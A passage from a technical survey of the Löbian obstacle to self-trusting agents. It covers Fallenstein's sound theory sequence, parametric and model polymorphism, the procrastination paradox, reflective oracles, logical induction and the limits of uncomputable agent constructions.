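2. The extra axiom of Dₙ then has a false condition and adds nothing, so Dₙ is equivalent to PA.
3. The theory before it, Dₙ₋₁, is equivalent to PA+1, the one before that to PA+2, and so on back to D₀.
4. ZFC proves that all of these theories are consistent, so D₀ is consistent.

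ZFC therefore proves that if D₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent. If D₀ were inconsistent, ZFC would prove that too, because the derivation of a contradiction can be checked. ZFC would then prove its own consistency, which it can do only if it is inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, D₀ is too. The later theories are then also consistent, since if Dₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Dₙ would be too. The theories are also sound, because the one axiom each adds to PA is true.

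Each theory is weaker than the one before it, because Dₙ proves everything that Dₙ₊₁ proves and also proves that Dₙ₊₁ is consistent, which Dₙ₊₁ cannot prove. But the loss is limited. Logicians measure a theory's strength by an ordinal that shows, roughly, how far past the finite numbers the theory can extend proofs by induction. This ordinal never increases along the sequence, and since ordinals cannot decrease forever, it stays the same from some generation on. Fallenstein conjectured that it equals PA's ordinal throughout, but had not checked.

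Readers who doubt ZFC can replace it with D₀ itself in the definition. The construction then depends only on the consistency of PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on.

### Extending the sequence to discounted payoffs

A goal that is either achieved or not is a poor fit for most decisions. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) extends the result to agents that add up payoffs over time. Their agent has a default action for every situation. An untrusted component may suggest another action, but must supply a proof that this action is at least as good as the default. The agent takes the suggested action if the proof is valid and otherwise follows the default.

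Suppose the payoff at each step lies between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies it by a weight, where the weights have a finite sum. "The suggestion is at least as good as the default" then has the form of a safety goal, because if it is false, finitely many steps are enough to refute it. For example, suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the suggestion earns a weighted total of 0.3 over the first three steps, it can earn at most 1/8 more, which would bring it to 0.425. The claim is therefore false if the default has earned a weighted total of 0.5 by some step.

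An agent that uses Dₙ can therefore trust a later version's proof in Dₙ₊₁ that a suggestion is at least as good as the default, provided the payoffs and weights are computable fractions. But the agent must care less and less about the distant future, so it would regard a civilisation that flourishes for long enough and then dies out as almost as good as one that flourishes forever.

### One system for all generations

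In Fallenstein's sequence, each generation uses a different theory. *Parametric polymorphism*, another idea of Fallenstein's, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set out in their 2013 paper, lets all generations use the same one. It adds to PA a symbol κ, which stands for some whole number that the axioms do not specify. The resulting system, Tκ, has this axiom for every formula φ:

**κ > 0 → (□φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1)).**

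Here □ means provability in Tκ itself. If κ is positive, whatever Tκ proves about κ is true of κ − 1. Each act of trust therefore lowers κ by one.

Löb's theorem does not apply, because Tκ cannot prove that κ is positive. If it could, then taking φ to be 0 = 1 would give a proof in Tκ of its own consistency. But we can see from outside that the axioms are true whatever the value of κ:

- If κ is 0, each new axiom has a false condition, so it is true.
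- Suppose the axioms are true when κ is n. Everything Tκ proves is then true when κ is n. This is exactly what the new axioms require when κ is n + 1, so they are true in that case too.

To use this system, an agent gives its goal a time limit of κ steps. Suppose the successor acts only after proving in Tκ that the greenhouse will stay above freezing for the next κ steps. If κ is 0, the agent has nothing to prove. If κ is positive, the agent can use the axiom to conclude that the successor's action is safe for κ − 1 steps, and the step before the successor acts brings the total to κ. So the agent can approve a successor that uses the same system and rule.

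We know that the conclusion holds for every value of κ, so the greenhouse never freezes. The agent cannot conclude this, because it knows only that the greenhouse is safe for κ steps and does not know that κ is at least 1. It is also unclear what κ would represent to an agent with these beliefs.

### Replacing the counter with a hierarchy of universes

In 2015, Fallenstein and the computer scientist Ramana Kumar developed *model polymorphism*, which gives the counter a definite meaning. The method uses higher-order logic, which can quantify over properties and functions as well as objects. Several proof-checking programs are based on this logic.

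The construction relies on strongly inaccessible cardinals. These are infinite sizes so large that the usual ways of building bigger sets from smaller ones never reach them. The sets below such a size form a self-contained universe in which the axioms of the logic hold. Let Uₙ be the statement that there are at least n of these cardinals, and let S be the logic. For any formula φ about finite matters, such as what happens in the first n steps, S proves:

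**Uₙ₊₁ → (□(for every m, Uₘ → φ(m)) → φ(n)).**

Suppose there are n + 1 of these cardinals. The largest gives a universe that contains the other n, so Uₙ is true inside it. Everything S proves is true in that universe, so if S proves "for every m, Uₘ → φ(m)", then φ(n) is true there. A statement about finite matters means the same thing inside the universe and outside it, so φ(n) is true outside it too.

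This serves the same purpose as the axiom for κ, but S proves the implication instead of assuming it. An agent can take an action if S proves "for every m, if Uₘ, then the greenhouse is safe for m steps". The argument used for Tκ shows that the agent can approve a successor that follows the same rule, but each act of trust uses up one cardinal.

The agents' proofs guarantee safety for m steps only if we assume Uₘ. To conclude that the greenhouse is safe forever, we have to assume that Uₘ is acceptable for every m. ZFC cannot prove even U₁, unless ZFC is inconsistent. However, a calculation can settle whether the greenhouse is safe for m steps, so the earlier argument about consistency applies. We need only assume that adding Uₘ to S creates no contradiction, even if we doubt that these enormous sets exist.

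### The procrastination paradox

All of these repairs restrict trust in some way. Fallenstein and Soares give an example of what would go wrong if each theory in a chain trusted the next completely, for every kind of goal. An agent wants a button to get pressed but doesn't care when. At each step, it can press the button or wait. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. The button gets pressed in both cases, so it concludes that waiting is fine, and waits. Every later step is the same, so the button never gets pressed.

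We can turn this into a proof about any infinite chain of theories E₀, E₁, E₂ and so on, in which each Eₙ extends PA and proves that everything Eₙ₊₁ proves is true. Let agent n press the button unless Eₙ proves that some later agent will. Eₙ can reason as follows:

1. Either agent n + 1 presses the button, or Eₙ₊₁ proves that an agent after n + 1 will press it.
2. If Eₙ₊₁ proves this, it is true, because Eₙ trusts Eₙ₊₁.
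3. So in either case, some agent after n presses the button.

Eₙ proves that a later agent will press the button, so agent n does not press it. This holds for every n, so nobody presses the button, and every theory in the chain proves something false.

The reasoning doesn't depend on how the theories came to trust each other. It has an inductive step but no base case, since each agent relies on the next to act and no agent has to act itself.

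Yudkowsky reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong, which he calls the Procrastination Theorem. It states that the theories in any such chain have only nonstandard models, which are structures that obey the axioms but contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number. In such a structure, "someone presses the button" can be true because someone presses it at a step that can't be reached by counting.

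Yudkowsky and Herreshoff built a chain of this kind in 2013, using the same condition about ZFC as Fallenstein's later sequence but requiring complete trust in the next theory. Fallenstein notes that its theories are consistent but unsound. They even prove that ZFC is inconsistent. An agent could rely on such a theory without ever reaching a contradiction, but it would still not press the button.

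Soundness is enough to avoid the paradox. If an agent leaves the button only when its system proves that someone will press it, and the system is sound, then someone will. The other repairs avoid the paradox in different ways:

- An agent that uses T₇ in the finite tower of theories can leave the button to one that uses T₆, and so on, but the agent that uses T₀ has no successor it can trust in this way and presses the button itself. The tower allows at most seven delays.
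- In Fallenstein's sound sequence, "the button eventually gets pressed" is not a safety goal, so an agent cannot trust its successor's proof of it.
- With parametric polymorphism, the agent would have to prove that the button gets pressed even if κ is 0, when it can trust nobody.
- With model polymorphism, it would have to prove the same for m = 0, without assuming any inaccessible cardinals.

An agent that uses ordinary ZFC also presses the button, because it cannot prove that its later self is trustworthy. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. They argue that the paradox depends only on enough trust in a successor's reasoning, not on formal proofs, and they report that it also arises in a system that uses probabilities.

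The button also shows why the agent's default action matters. If pressing is the default, an agent that can prove nothing still does the right thing. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for a program that rewrites itself when it proves that a rewrite is better. Its default is to carry on unchanged. Fallenstein and Soares point out that this makes it hard for the machine to prove that any rewrite is an improvement. The machine cannot prove that its own system is consistent, and in an inconsistent system it could find a proof in favour of any course of action, including the best one. It therefore cannot rule out that carrying on unchanged is already optimal.

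### Could the agent keep its trust outside the logic?

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a forum post, argues that whether a logic is sound depends on what its symbols refer to in the world, which the logic alone cannot determine. A chess program whose rules omit castling can reason without error and still reach false conclusions about a game. On this view, the agent should treat the soundness of its logic L as a belief *about* L, test that belief against experience, and use it to accept any proof in L, whoever supplies it.

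A commenter replied that the agent then has a larger system, L′, which is L plus the belief that L is sound. The agent can trust a successor that uses only L. But to trust others as the agent does, a successor would need L′, and the agent has no belief that L′ is sound. The post's author answered that the agent needs to trust only the successor's proofs in L, and the successor doesn't need to share its belief that L is sound.

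This answer works for one generation. If the successor must approve another agent, it needs a reason to trust that agent's proofs, and the original agent must trust the reasoning that relies on this. The proposal then reduces to the tower of theories, in which each agent has less trust to pass on than the one before. The commenter also asked how the agent would act differently from the one in the Löbian obstacle, and the post gives no new rule for choosing actions. Treating soundness as an uncertain belief is a more substantial change, but it requires an account of how an agent reasons with such beliefs.

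### Theories that prove their own consistency

Löb's theorem depends on the diagonal lemma and the three conditions on □. A system that fails one of these conditions can sometimes prove things about itself that PA cannot.

From the 1990s on, the computer scientist Dan Willard constructed self-verifying theories, which are consistent and prove their own consistency. They take subtraction and division as basic operations instead of addition and multiplication, and they do not prove that every pair of numbers has a product. One can still state and check facts about particular products in them.

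This matters because a proof is coded by a number, and combining two proofs produces a longer proof with a much larger code. PA proves that this larger number always exists, and uses that fact to establish distribution and internal necessitation. A theory that cannot prove that large enough numbers exist cannot establish both conditions for its own proofs, so the proof of Löb's theorem fails.

Willard's theories can prove that every two numbers have a sum if they claim consistency only for restricted kinds of proof that do not use intermediate lemmas. To claim consistency for ordinary proofs, they must also give up proving that every two numbers have a sum. Results by Pavel Pudlák and Robert Solovay show that a theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency for ordinary proofs if it proves even that every number has a successor.

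These theories are of limited use to an agent that builds other agents. Willard showed in 2001 that they prove only an approximation of the full self-trust principle. The earlier argument that consistency is enough for safety goals doesn't work in these theories, because it requires them to prove that any calculation can be turned into a proof. An agent also has to reason about how long programs run, and it would be badly handicapped if it couldn't prove that n × n steps is always a definite number of steps.

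### Logics of knowledge and belief

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* considers the same choice for logics of knowledge and belief that become inconsistent, by Löb's theorem, once they allow self-referential sentences. Their counterpart to internal necessitation is *positive introspection*, the principle that if an agent knows something, it knows that it knows it.

One of the paper's examples is a system by Kraus and Lehmann that combines knowledge and belief. Agents in this system believe, of each statement, that if they believe it then it is true. By Löb's theorem, an agent with this seemingly ordinary self-confidence believes every statement.

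The paper rejects banning self-referential sentences, because people can understand them and advanced artificial agents presumably will too. Game theorists also rely on them when they define common knowledge as "everyone knows P, and everyone knows this". Another option is to drop the requirement that knowledge is true, so an agent could vouch for its knowledge only one item at a time. The paper leaves this for future work because it would conflict with almost everything philosophers have said about knowledge. It proposes two sets of axioms, which it calls "Reasonable" and "Supported".

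A logic of knowledge can avoid Löb's theorem and still be inconsistent. Suppose knowledge is always true, the agent knows everything the logic proves, and the language contains the sentence "the agent does not know this sentence". If the agent knew the sentence, it would be true, so the agent would not know it. The agent therefore does not know the sentence, so the sentence is true. The logic has now proved the sentence, so the agent knows it, which is a contradiction. David Kaplan and Richard Montague published a version of this argument, the paradox of the knower, in 1960. The argument does not use positive introspection, so a logic that drops that principle but keeps the other assumptions is still inconsistent.

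If an agent claims only that its beliefs are consistent, giving up positive introspection does remove the contradiction. The agent might then believe something without believing that it believes it, which would make its own behaviour harder to predict. It would also lose the usual proof that two FairBots cooperate, though Payor's lemma would still hold.

### Tiling without proofs of every action

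Payor's lemma does not restore trust, because although its proof passes through □x → x, it reaches this statement only when it can go on to prove x. The lemma assumes that x holds if S proves □x → x. This is reasonable if x says that a group of agents cooperates and the agents do so when they see that the group is trustworthy, but not if x says that a greenhouse stays warm, since proving something about the greenhouse has no effect on its temperature.

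The more recent tiling results concern agents that don't need to prove each action achieves a goal. Demski and colleagues sketch basic results for agents that maximise expected utility under several versions of updateless decision theory. They assume, among other things, that the agent is right about which action its future self will judge best.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes this assumption to allow a small error ε. The error does not grow through the argument, so the agent might gain up to ε by modifying itself when it should have left itself alone. This is reassuring for a single decision, but showing that the design will last requires the error to shrink towards zero as the agent learns. It must shrink simultaneously for all the self-modifications the agent is considering, since each could change what the later agent observes. The argument does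 not establish whether a learning agent can meet this condition, which depends on how the agent learns.

The table compares the main repairs, including the finite tower of theories.

| Repair | Goals covered | Assumption added | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite tower of theories | Any goal | Each theory below the agent's own is sound | Trust runs out after a fixed number of generations |
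| Infinite chain with complete trust | Any goal | Each theory proves the next one sound | Every theory is unsound, and nobody presses the button |
| Fallenstein's sound sequence | "Nothing bad ever happens"; discounted payoffs | ZFC is consistent | Each theory is weaker than the last; no trust for "eventually" goals |
| Parametric polymorphism | Goals with a limit of κ steps | Axioms about an unspecified number κ | The agent cannot prove that κ is positive, or that it will be safe forever |
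| Model polymorphism | Goals with a limit of m steps | m inaccessible cardinals, for every m | ZFC cannot justify the assumption; no trust for "eventually" goals |
| Willard's self-verifying theories | The theory's own consistency | None, but products need not exist | No full self-trust; too weak for much reasoning about programs |
| Löb-safe logics | Statements about knowledge and belief | Weaker axioms for knowledge or belief | Dropping introspection alone leaves the paradox of the knower |
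| Tiling for expected-utility maximisers | Expected utility | The agent correctly predicts its future self's choices | Prediction errors carry over and must shrink with learning |

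## Does replacing proof with probability remove the obstacle?

An agent could trust its future judgement as people do, by treating it as probably sound, and Löb's theorem would no longer apply directly. But if the agent's language has a symbol for the probabilities it assigns, self-reference is still possible, because the diagonal lemma gives a sentence L equivalent to "the agent assigns L a probability below one half".

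Let L be the sentence "The agent assigns L a probability below 1/2." An agent that knows its own probabilities exactly cannot consistently assign L any probability. If it assigns less than 1/2, it knows that L is true and should assign 1. If it assigns 1/2 or more, it knows that L is false and should assign 0. Replacing proof with probability is therefore not enough, because the agent's knowledge of its own probabilities must also be slightly imperfect.

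### Slight uncertainty about one's own probabilities

In 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz showed how small this imperfection can be. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem: a language that cannot define its own truth can still describe its own probabilities. The agent satisfies the following *probabilistic reflection principle* for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

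**If a < Pr(φ) < b, then Pr("a < Pr(φ) < b") = 1.**

The Pr inside the quotation marks is a symbol in the agent's language, and the others stand for the probabilities the agent actually assigns. An agent that gives rain a probability of 0.3 is certain that this probability lies between 0.29 and 0.31, and also between 0.2999 and 0.3001. But it need not be certain that the probability is exactly 0.3.

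Suppose the agent assigns 0.3 to L. It is then certain that its probability for L lies between 0.2 and 0.4, so it is certain of L and should have assigned 1. If it assigns 0.7, the same reasoning gives 0. The only stable value is 1/2. The agent is then certain that its probability for L lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and within any narrower range around 1/2, but the principle never makes it certain whether the probability is below 1/2, and it gives even odds that it is. In fact the probability is exactly 1/2, so L is false, but the agent can't be certain of this, because it would then have to assign 0 to L.

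The same imprecision blocks the proof of Löb's theorem. Suppose we read □φ as "my probability for φ is above 0.99". If the agent gives both φ → χ and φ a probability just above 0.99, the laws of probability guarantee only a probability above 0.98 for χ, so distribution fails. If we read □φ as "my probability for φ is 1", necessitation fails instead, because an agent that is certain of φ is certain only that its probability for φ exceeds every fraction below 1.

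The agent can still trust itself to a high degree. For example, the sentence "my probability for this sentence is below 0.99" gets probability 0.99 by the argument for L. The corresponding instance of self-trust is "if my probability for that sentence is at least 0.99, then it is true". The condition is the negation of the sentence, so the whole implication is equivalent to the sentence, and the agent also assigns it probability 0.99.

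The probabilistic counterpart of Henkin's sentence also behaves differently. S has to prove Henkin's sentence, but the reflection principle allows the counterpart, "my probability for this sentence is above one half", to have probability 0, 1/2 or 1. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* studies sentences of this kind and came from an attempt to prove a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem.

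An older approach lets such sentences be neither true nor false. According to the 2013 draft, its drawbacks are that such languages cannot express which of their sentences are undefined, and that many harmless statements about self-reference become undefined too. *How to express self-referential probability* nevertheless develops the approach for probabilities, using Saul Kripke's theory of truth. It states introspection with a truth predicate: if it is *true* that the agent's probability for φ has some value, the agent is certain that this is true.

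Christiano and his co-authors still had to show that some assignment satisfies their principle for all sentences at once. Each coherent assignment of probabilities has a set of assignments that describe it correctly in the sense of the principle, and we want an assignment that belongs to its own set. For L alone, we can graph the probabilities that assignments in this set may give L against the probability that the original assignment gives it. If the original probability is below 1/2, the new one must be 1. If it is above 1/2, the new one must be 0, and at exactly 1/2 any value from 0 to 1 is allowed. The graph therefore runs along the top, drops vertically at 1/2 and continues along the bottom, crossing the diagonal at 1/2. If the principle also covered the endpoints a and b, the vertical part would be missing and the graph would jump over the diagonal. A generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point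 theorem guarantees that, for all sentences together, some assignment belongs to its own set.

The theorem shows that a crossing exists but gives no procedure for finding it. The resulting probabilities equal 1 for every sentence arithmetic proves and 0 for every sentence it refutes. No program can compute them, because even approximating them to within 1/4 would let it separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which is known to be impossible. Self-referential probability also does not resolve the procrastination paradox, as Fallenstein and Soares reported.

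### Oracles that answer at random

An agent also has to predict other agents, including some as capable as itself. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) starts with the game of Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Two deterministic programs cannot both predict each other perfectly and play to win, because whichever one is about to lose would change its choice. A halting oracle does not help, because it can tell whether any ordinary program halts but gives no answers about programs that consult the oracle.

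A *reflective oracle* answers questions about programs that consult it. Each question has the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?" The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

We can turn L into a program M that asks the oracle whether M's own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, and outputs 1 exactly when the answer is no. If that probability were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer yes and M would never output 1. If it were below 1/2, the oracle would always answer no and M would always output 1. The probability must therefore be exactly 1/2, so the oracle has to answer yes half the time. M cannot contradict the oracle because each question gets a fresh random answer that is not available to M in advance.

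An agent can use one such question to choose between two actions, 0 and 1. It asks the oracle about a program that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, where u₀ and u₁ are the expected payoffs of the actions on a scale from 0 to 1. If u₀ is 0.8 and u₁ is 0.6, this probability is 0.4, which is below 1/2, so the oracle answers no and the agent takes action 0. Calculating the payoffs may involve other agents that are consulting the same oracle about this one.

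In Matching Pennies, the only stable outcome is that both agents are indifferent between heads and tails, and the oracle's random answers make each play heads half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only its own. Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that produces it. Each player treats the others as ordinary parts of its environment, so the theory doesn't need to give players a special status.

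These agents have no Löbian obstacle. To decide whether to build a successor, an agent can ask the oracle about the expected payoff, and the oracle is right by definition. But the oracle also removes most of the original problem, which was to approve a successor without foreseeing its decisions, because the agent can obtain the probability of each decision.

The proof that a reflective oracle exists uses the same kind of fixed-point theorem as the 2013 result. For a finite set of n questions, if the programs ask only questions in the set and each asks at most B of them, one can construct a game with n(2B + 1) players whose Nash equilibria give the oracle's answers. For M's single question, the game has three players. An oracle for all programs has to answer infinitely many questions consistently, and no program can compute its answers exactly.

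It can, however, be *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to the right answer, but never indicates how close its current guess is. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses such oracles to solve a problem that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed in 1993. Players in a repeated game learn to predict each other if each gives some positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others use. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

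Wyeth and colleagues construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to every reasonable prior over the class. In a known repeated game, players with such priors come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium. When they don't know the game, they can still do so by Thompson sampling, in which they choose a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and act as if it were true. A 2016 conference version covered unknown games but, according to the later paper, did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's problem. The later paper also constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

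All of these strategies are limit-computable. This improves on a bare existence proof, but a player has to move at some definite time, and it cannot tell then whether its current approximation is accurate.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an actual algorithm by requiring good probabilities only in the long run. A *logical inductor* revises its probabilities for mathematical sentences every day, while a slow process lists theorems. We can think of Pₙ(φ), its probability for φ on day n, as the price of a share that pays $1 if φ is true. By definition, no trader with a strategy computable in polynomial time can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. Prices therefore have to converge, because if the price of a share kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high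 forever.

L becomes a series of sentences, where Lₙ is equivalent to "the price of Lₙ on day n is below 50 cents". If the price were 40 cents every day, every share would pay $1, and a trader who bought them all would gain 60 cents on each. If the price were 60 cents every day, every share would be worthless, and a trader could profit by selling them. So the price of Lₙ on day n tends to 50 cents as n grows. It may be slightly above or below 50 cents on any one day, but no efficient trader can profit by predicting which.

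The algorithm finds these prices by solving a smaller fixed-point problem every day. Only finitely many sentences are for sale, and traders' orders must change continuously with the prices, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees prices at which the traders' combined order for the day cannot make a profit, whichever sentences turn out to be true. An approximate solution is enough, so the algorithm tries lists of fractions as prices until one limits the possible profit on day n to at most 1/2ⁿ dollars. The total possible profit over all days is therefore at most one dollar.

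Logical inductors also trust their later beliefs. To state the theorem, let m be a later day, let p be a probability and let δ be a small positive number. Let I be 0 if Pₘ(φ) is at most p and 1 if it is at least p + δ, with a steady rise in between. Write Eₙ for the expected value on day n, counting φ as 1 if true and 0 if false. Then:

**Eₙ(φ × I) ≳ p × Eₙ(I).**

The sign ≳ means that the left side falls short of the right by at most an amount that tends to zero as n grows. The choices of φ, p, δ and m can vary with n, provided they follow a pattern the inductor can compute efficiently enough. Roughly, the inductor's current probability for φ, conditional on its later giving φ a probability above 95%, is at least 95%, even if its current unconditional probability for φ is low.

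The function I rises gradually because the theorem would be false with a sharp threshold. Consider the sentence "on day m, my probability for this sentence will be below one half". If the inductor supposes that the later probability will be exactly 1/2, the sentence must be false, so the inductor assigns it a probability near 0. If it supposes only that the later probability will be extremely close to 1/2, it assigns the sentence a probability of about 1/2. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes this as limited-precision access to later beliefs. The trust covers everything the inductor will come to believe, including conclusions it reaches without proof.

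Unlike the self-trust principle in a proof system, this kind of trust does not lead the inductor to believe everything. The inductor can consider φ likely given that it later comes to believe φ, while expecting not to.

It can also become confident that its own axioms won't lead to a contradiction within a given proof length. Let Con(S, f(n)) be the statement that no proof from S of at most f(n) symbols reaches a contradiction. If S is consistent and f is any computable function, the inductor's probability on day n for Con(S, f(n)) tends to 1. This holds even if f grows so fast that the probability is high long before anyone could check all those proofs. The same is true for any other consistent theory with a computable list of axioms, so an inductor based on PA can come to assign high probability to these statements about ZFC if ZFC is consistent.

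Garrabrant and colleagues admit that this result alone is unimpressive, because a program could achieve it by assuming every theory is consistent until it finds a contradiction. But inductors also learn to reject inconsistent theories promptly. If a program can efficiently generate a list of inconsistent theories, the probability an inductor assigns on day n to the nth theory being inconsistent tends to 1 as n grows, even if the shortest contradictions are extremely long.

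The inductor never becomes certain of the unrestricted statement Con(S), which a sound S can neither prove nor refute. If the price of such a sentence fell towards zero, a trader could buy one share for 50 cents or less, another for 25 cents or less, and so on. The trader would never spend more than $1 in total, but because S never refutes the sentence, the possible value of the shares would grow without limit. The inductor's defining condition rules this out, so the price must stay above some positive number. By a similar argument, the price can't approach $1 either.

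### How long logical induction takes

The logical induction algorithm is computable, unlike the earlier constructions, but nobody could use it for serious work. On day n it combines the first n traders from an endless list and searches for suitable prices by brute force. For each candidate list of prices, it checks every combination of truth values for the sentences on sale, and each extra sentence doubles the number of combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "underspecified", because it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions. They describe the whole account as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

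However fast a logical inductor runs, we cannot compute in general how long to wait for good probabilities. Suppose a computable function gave, for any sentence and any level below 100%, such as 99%, the day after which the sentence's probability would stay above that level if the sentence were provable. We could then decide whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while also checking whether its probability had failed to stay above some level after that level's deadline. One of the two searches would always succeed, because the limiting probability of an unprovable sentence is below 100%. No program can decide provability in general, so no such function exists.

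### Agreeing with a successor's beliefs but not its choices

An agent could trust its successor's beliefs completely and still disapprove of the successor's decisions. Demski and colleagues discuss a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, in which a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $45, while refusing has an expected value of $0. After heads, an ordinary agent sees that paying would only lose it $10, so it refuses.

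The earlier agent expects this refusal. It accepts the later agent's beliefs, since the coin has landed heads, but it would still rewrite the later agent to pay. An updateless agent avoids the conflict because it chooses whatever it would have wanted to commit to beforehand.

It is easy to show that an updateless agent has no reason to rewrite itself if it chooses its whole policy at once and the environment rewards its behaviour, not how it is built. But such an agent makes only one decision, so it never has to trust a later one. When the agent makes its decisions separately, the main theorem of Demski and colleagues requires it to know the value of a future choice before knowing what that choice will be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

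Logical induction might provide a more realistic version of this knowledge, but several problems remain. An updateless agent relies on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost arbitrary because it has had no time to compute. The agent also needs probabilities for what it might later believe. On any given day, a logical inductor assigns probabilities to only finitely many sentences. A sentence listing all of those probabilities would be far longer than any of the sentences it covers, so it would have no probability itself. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified version, *Bayesian logical induction*, to address the second problem. Demski and Martín Soto defined an updateless agent using logical induction in 2023, but Demski and colleagues consider it a poor version, and it led to no tiling theorem.

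An agent choosing whether to build a successor must also compare what would happen if it did and if it didn't. The self-trust theorem doesn't cover this comparison, because it concerns what the agent believes given its later probabilities, not given an action it may never take. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* derives a tiling result by assuming a conditional form of trust in future beliefs, but calls this assumption "emphatically false in general". The assumption can hold under a special condition on what the later agent is certain of. The post's author thought it extremely plausible that logical inductors meet this condition in the limit, but did not know whether they do.

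The guarantees also hold only in the long run, and may not hold for any single rewrite an agent makes to itself. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* aims to make an agent's errors in judging its future choices vanish on average, but an occasional large error could still be disastrous if it affected a rewrite that the agent could not undo.

### Weighing arguments about oneself

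In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu suggested a different basis for self-trust. They look for a *heuristic estimator*, an algorithm that takes a mathematical quantity and a list of arguments about it and returns a best guess of its value. The arguments need not be proofs. For example, the estimator might treat two events as independent until it is given an argument that they are connected, and then revise its guess.

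They suggest that such an estimator might be able to trust itself because it weighs arguments instead of asserting implications. Once a proof system proves □φ → φ, the implication is permanent, and by Löb's theorem the system also proves φ. An estimator could instead treat "I will end up believing φ" as one reason to believe φ, which other arguments might outweigh.

This is only a hope, because the paper does not supply the algorithm. There is therefore no running time, and no self-trust theorem to compare with the one for logical induction. There is also no definite answer for L. Any algorithm that outputs a single number for "my estimate for this sentence is below one half" will be wrong by at least 1/2, because the sentence is true if the number is below 1/2 and false otherwise. An estimate of exactly 1/2 minimises the error, but an estimator that trusted itself would also have to recognise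 that this estimate makes the sentence false, and still not revise the estimate to 0.

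## Why is a construction that needs unbounded computation regarded with suspicion?

Nobody could run FairBot as Barasz and colleagues define it, and no program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. Critics of such constructions have several different complaints, which are easier to judge if we keep three questions apart:

- Can anyone run the agent, if only on an impossibly large computer?
- Does a theorem about the agent also hold for agents with limited resources?
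- Do real systems resemble the agent in the ways that matter?

A "no" to one question doesn't settle the others. Nobody can build a frictionless pendulum, for example, but its equations predict the swing of a real one quite well.

### Searches that have to fail before the agent can act

A program that carried out FairBot's search against DefectBot would run forever instead of defecting, and no other program can give FairBot's answer against every opponent. For any sentence φ, consider an opponent that searches for a PA proof of φ and cooperates if it finds one. If PA proves φ, it also proves that the opponent cooperates, so FairBot cooperates. If PA does not prove φ, the opponent never cooperates, so PA, if sound, does not prove that it does, and FairBot defects. A program that always gave FairBot's answer could therefore be used to decide whether PA proves any given sentence, which no program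 can do.

In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3*, Critch says his biggest complaint about the paper that introduced modal agents is that its "agents" are non-computable functions rather than algorithms, which the paper defines by fixed-point conditions instead of constructing. He is right that nobody can run them. The fast method for working out matches between modal agents doesn't change this, because it needs to be given both agents' rules.

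The usual fix is to limit the search to proofs of at most k symbols. The program then always halts, but we need a new argument to find out what it does.

### Agents too large for the worlds they model

Marcus Hutter's ideal agent AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives simpler ones more weight. AIXI is not itself computable, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI. The theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent is separate from its environment and exchanges only observations and actions with it. *Unbounded analysis*, an essay from the online encyclopedia Arbital, points out that nobody has a comparable definition for an agent that is part of its environment and could, for example, drop an anvil on its own head.

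Agents that try to predict each other by simulation have a related problem. Suppose each of two programs runs the other's code to the end and then takes at least one more step. If both halted, each would have taken more steps than the other, which is impossible. So at least one of them never halts, and the other never halts either because it can't finish the simulation.

Two agents with unlimited time and memory can reason about each other, as two FairBots do, because a proof about a program can be much shorter than the program's run. The agents cannot completely simulate each other, with or without a time limit. In the comments on *MIRI's Approach*, a 2015 post by Nate Soares of MIRI, one reader concluded instead that such agents cannot reason about each other at all. The reader proposed assuming strictly finite resources from the start and treating the infinite case as a limit.

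In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the mathematics of learning agents, describes an agent "too big to fit into its own hypothesis space" as a special case of non-realizability, which means that the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses. Any learner in a complicated world faces this problem, whether or not the world contains a copy of the learner. Kosoy's theory of *infra-Bayesianism* addresses it with hypotheses that only partly describe the environment. On this view, the mistake is to assume that one hypothesis is exactly right, and an agent with modest resources can make it too.

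### Fixed points that nobody can find

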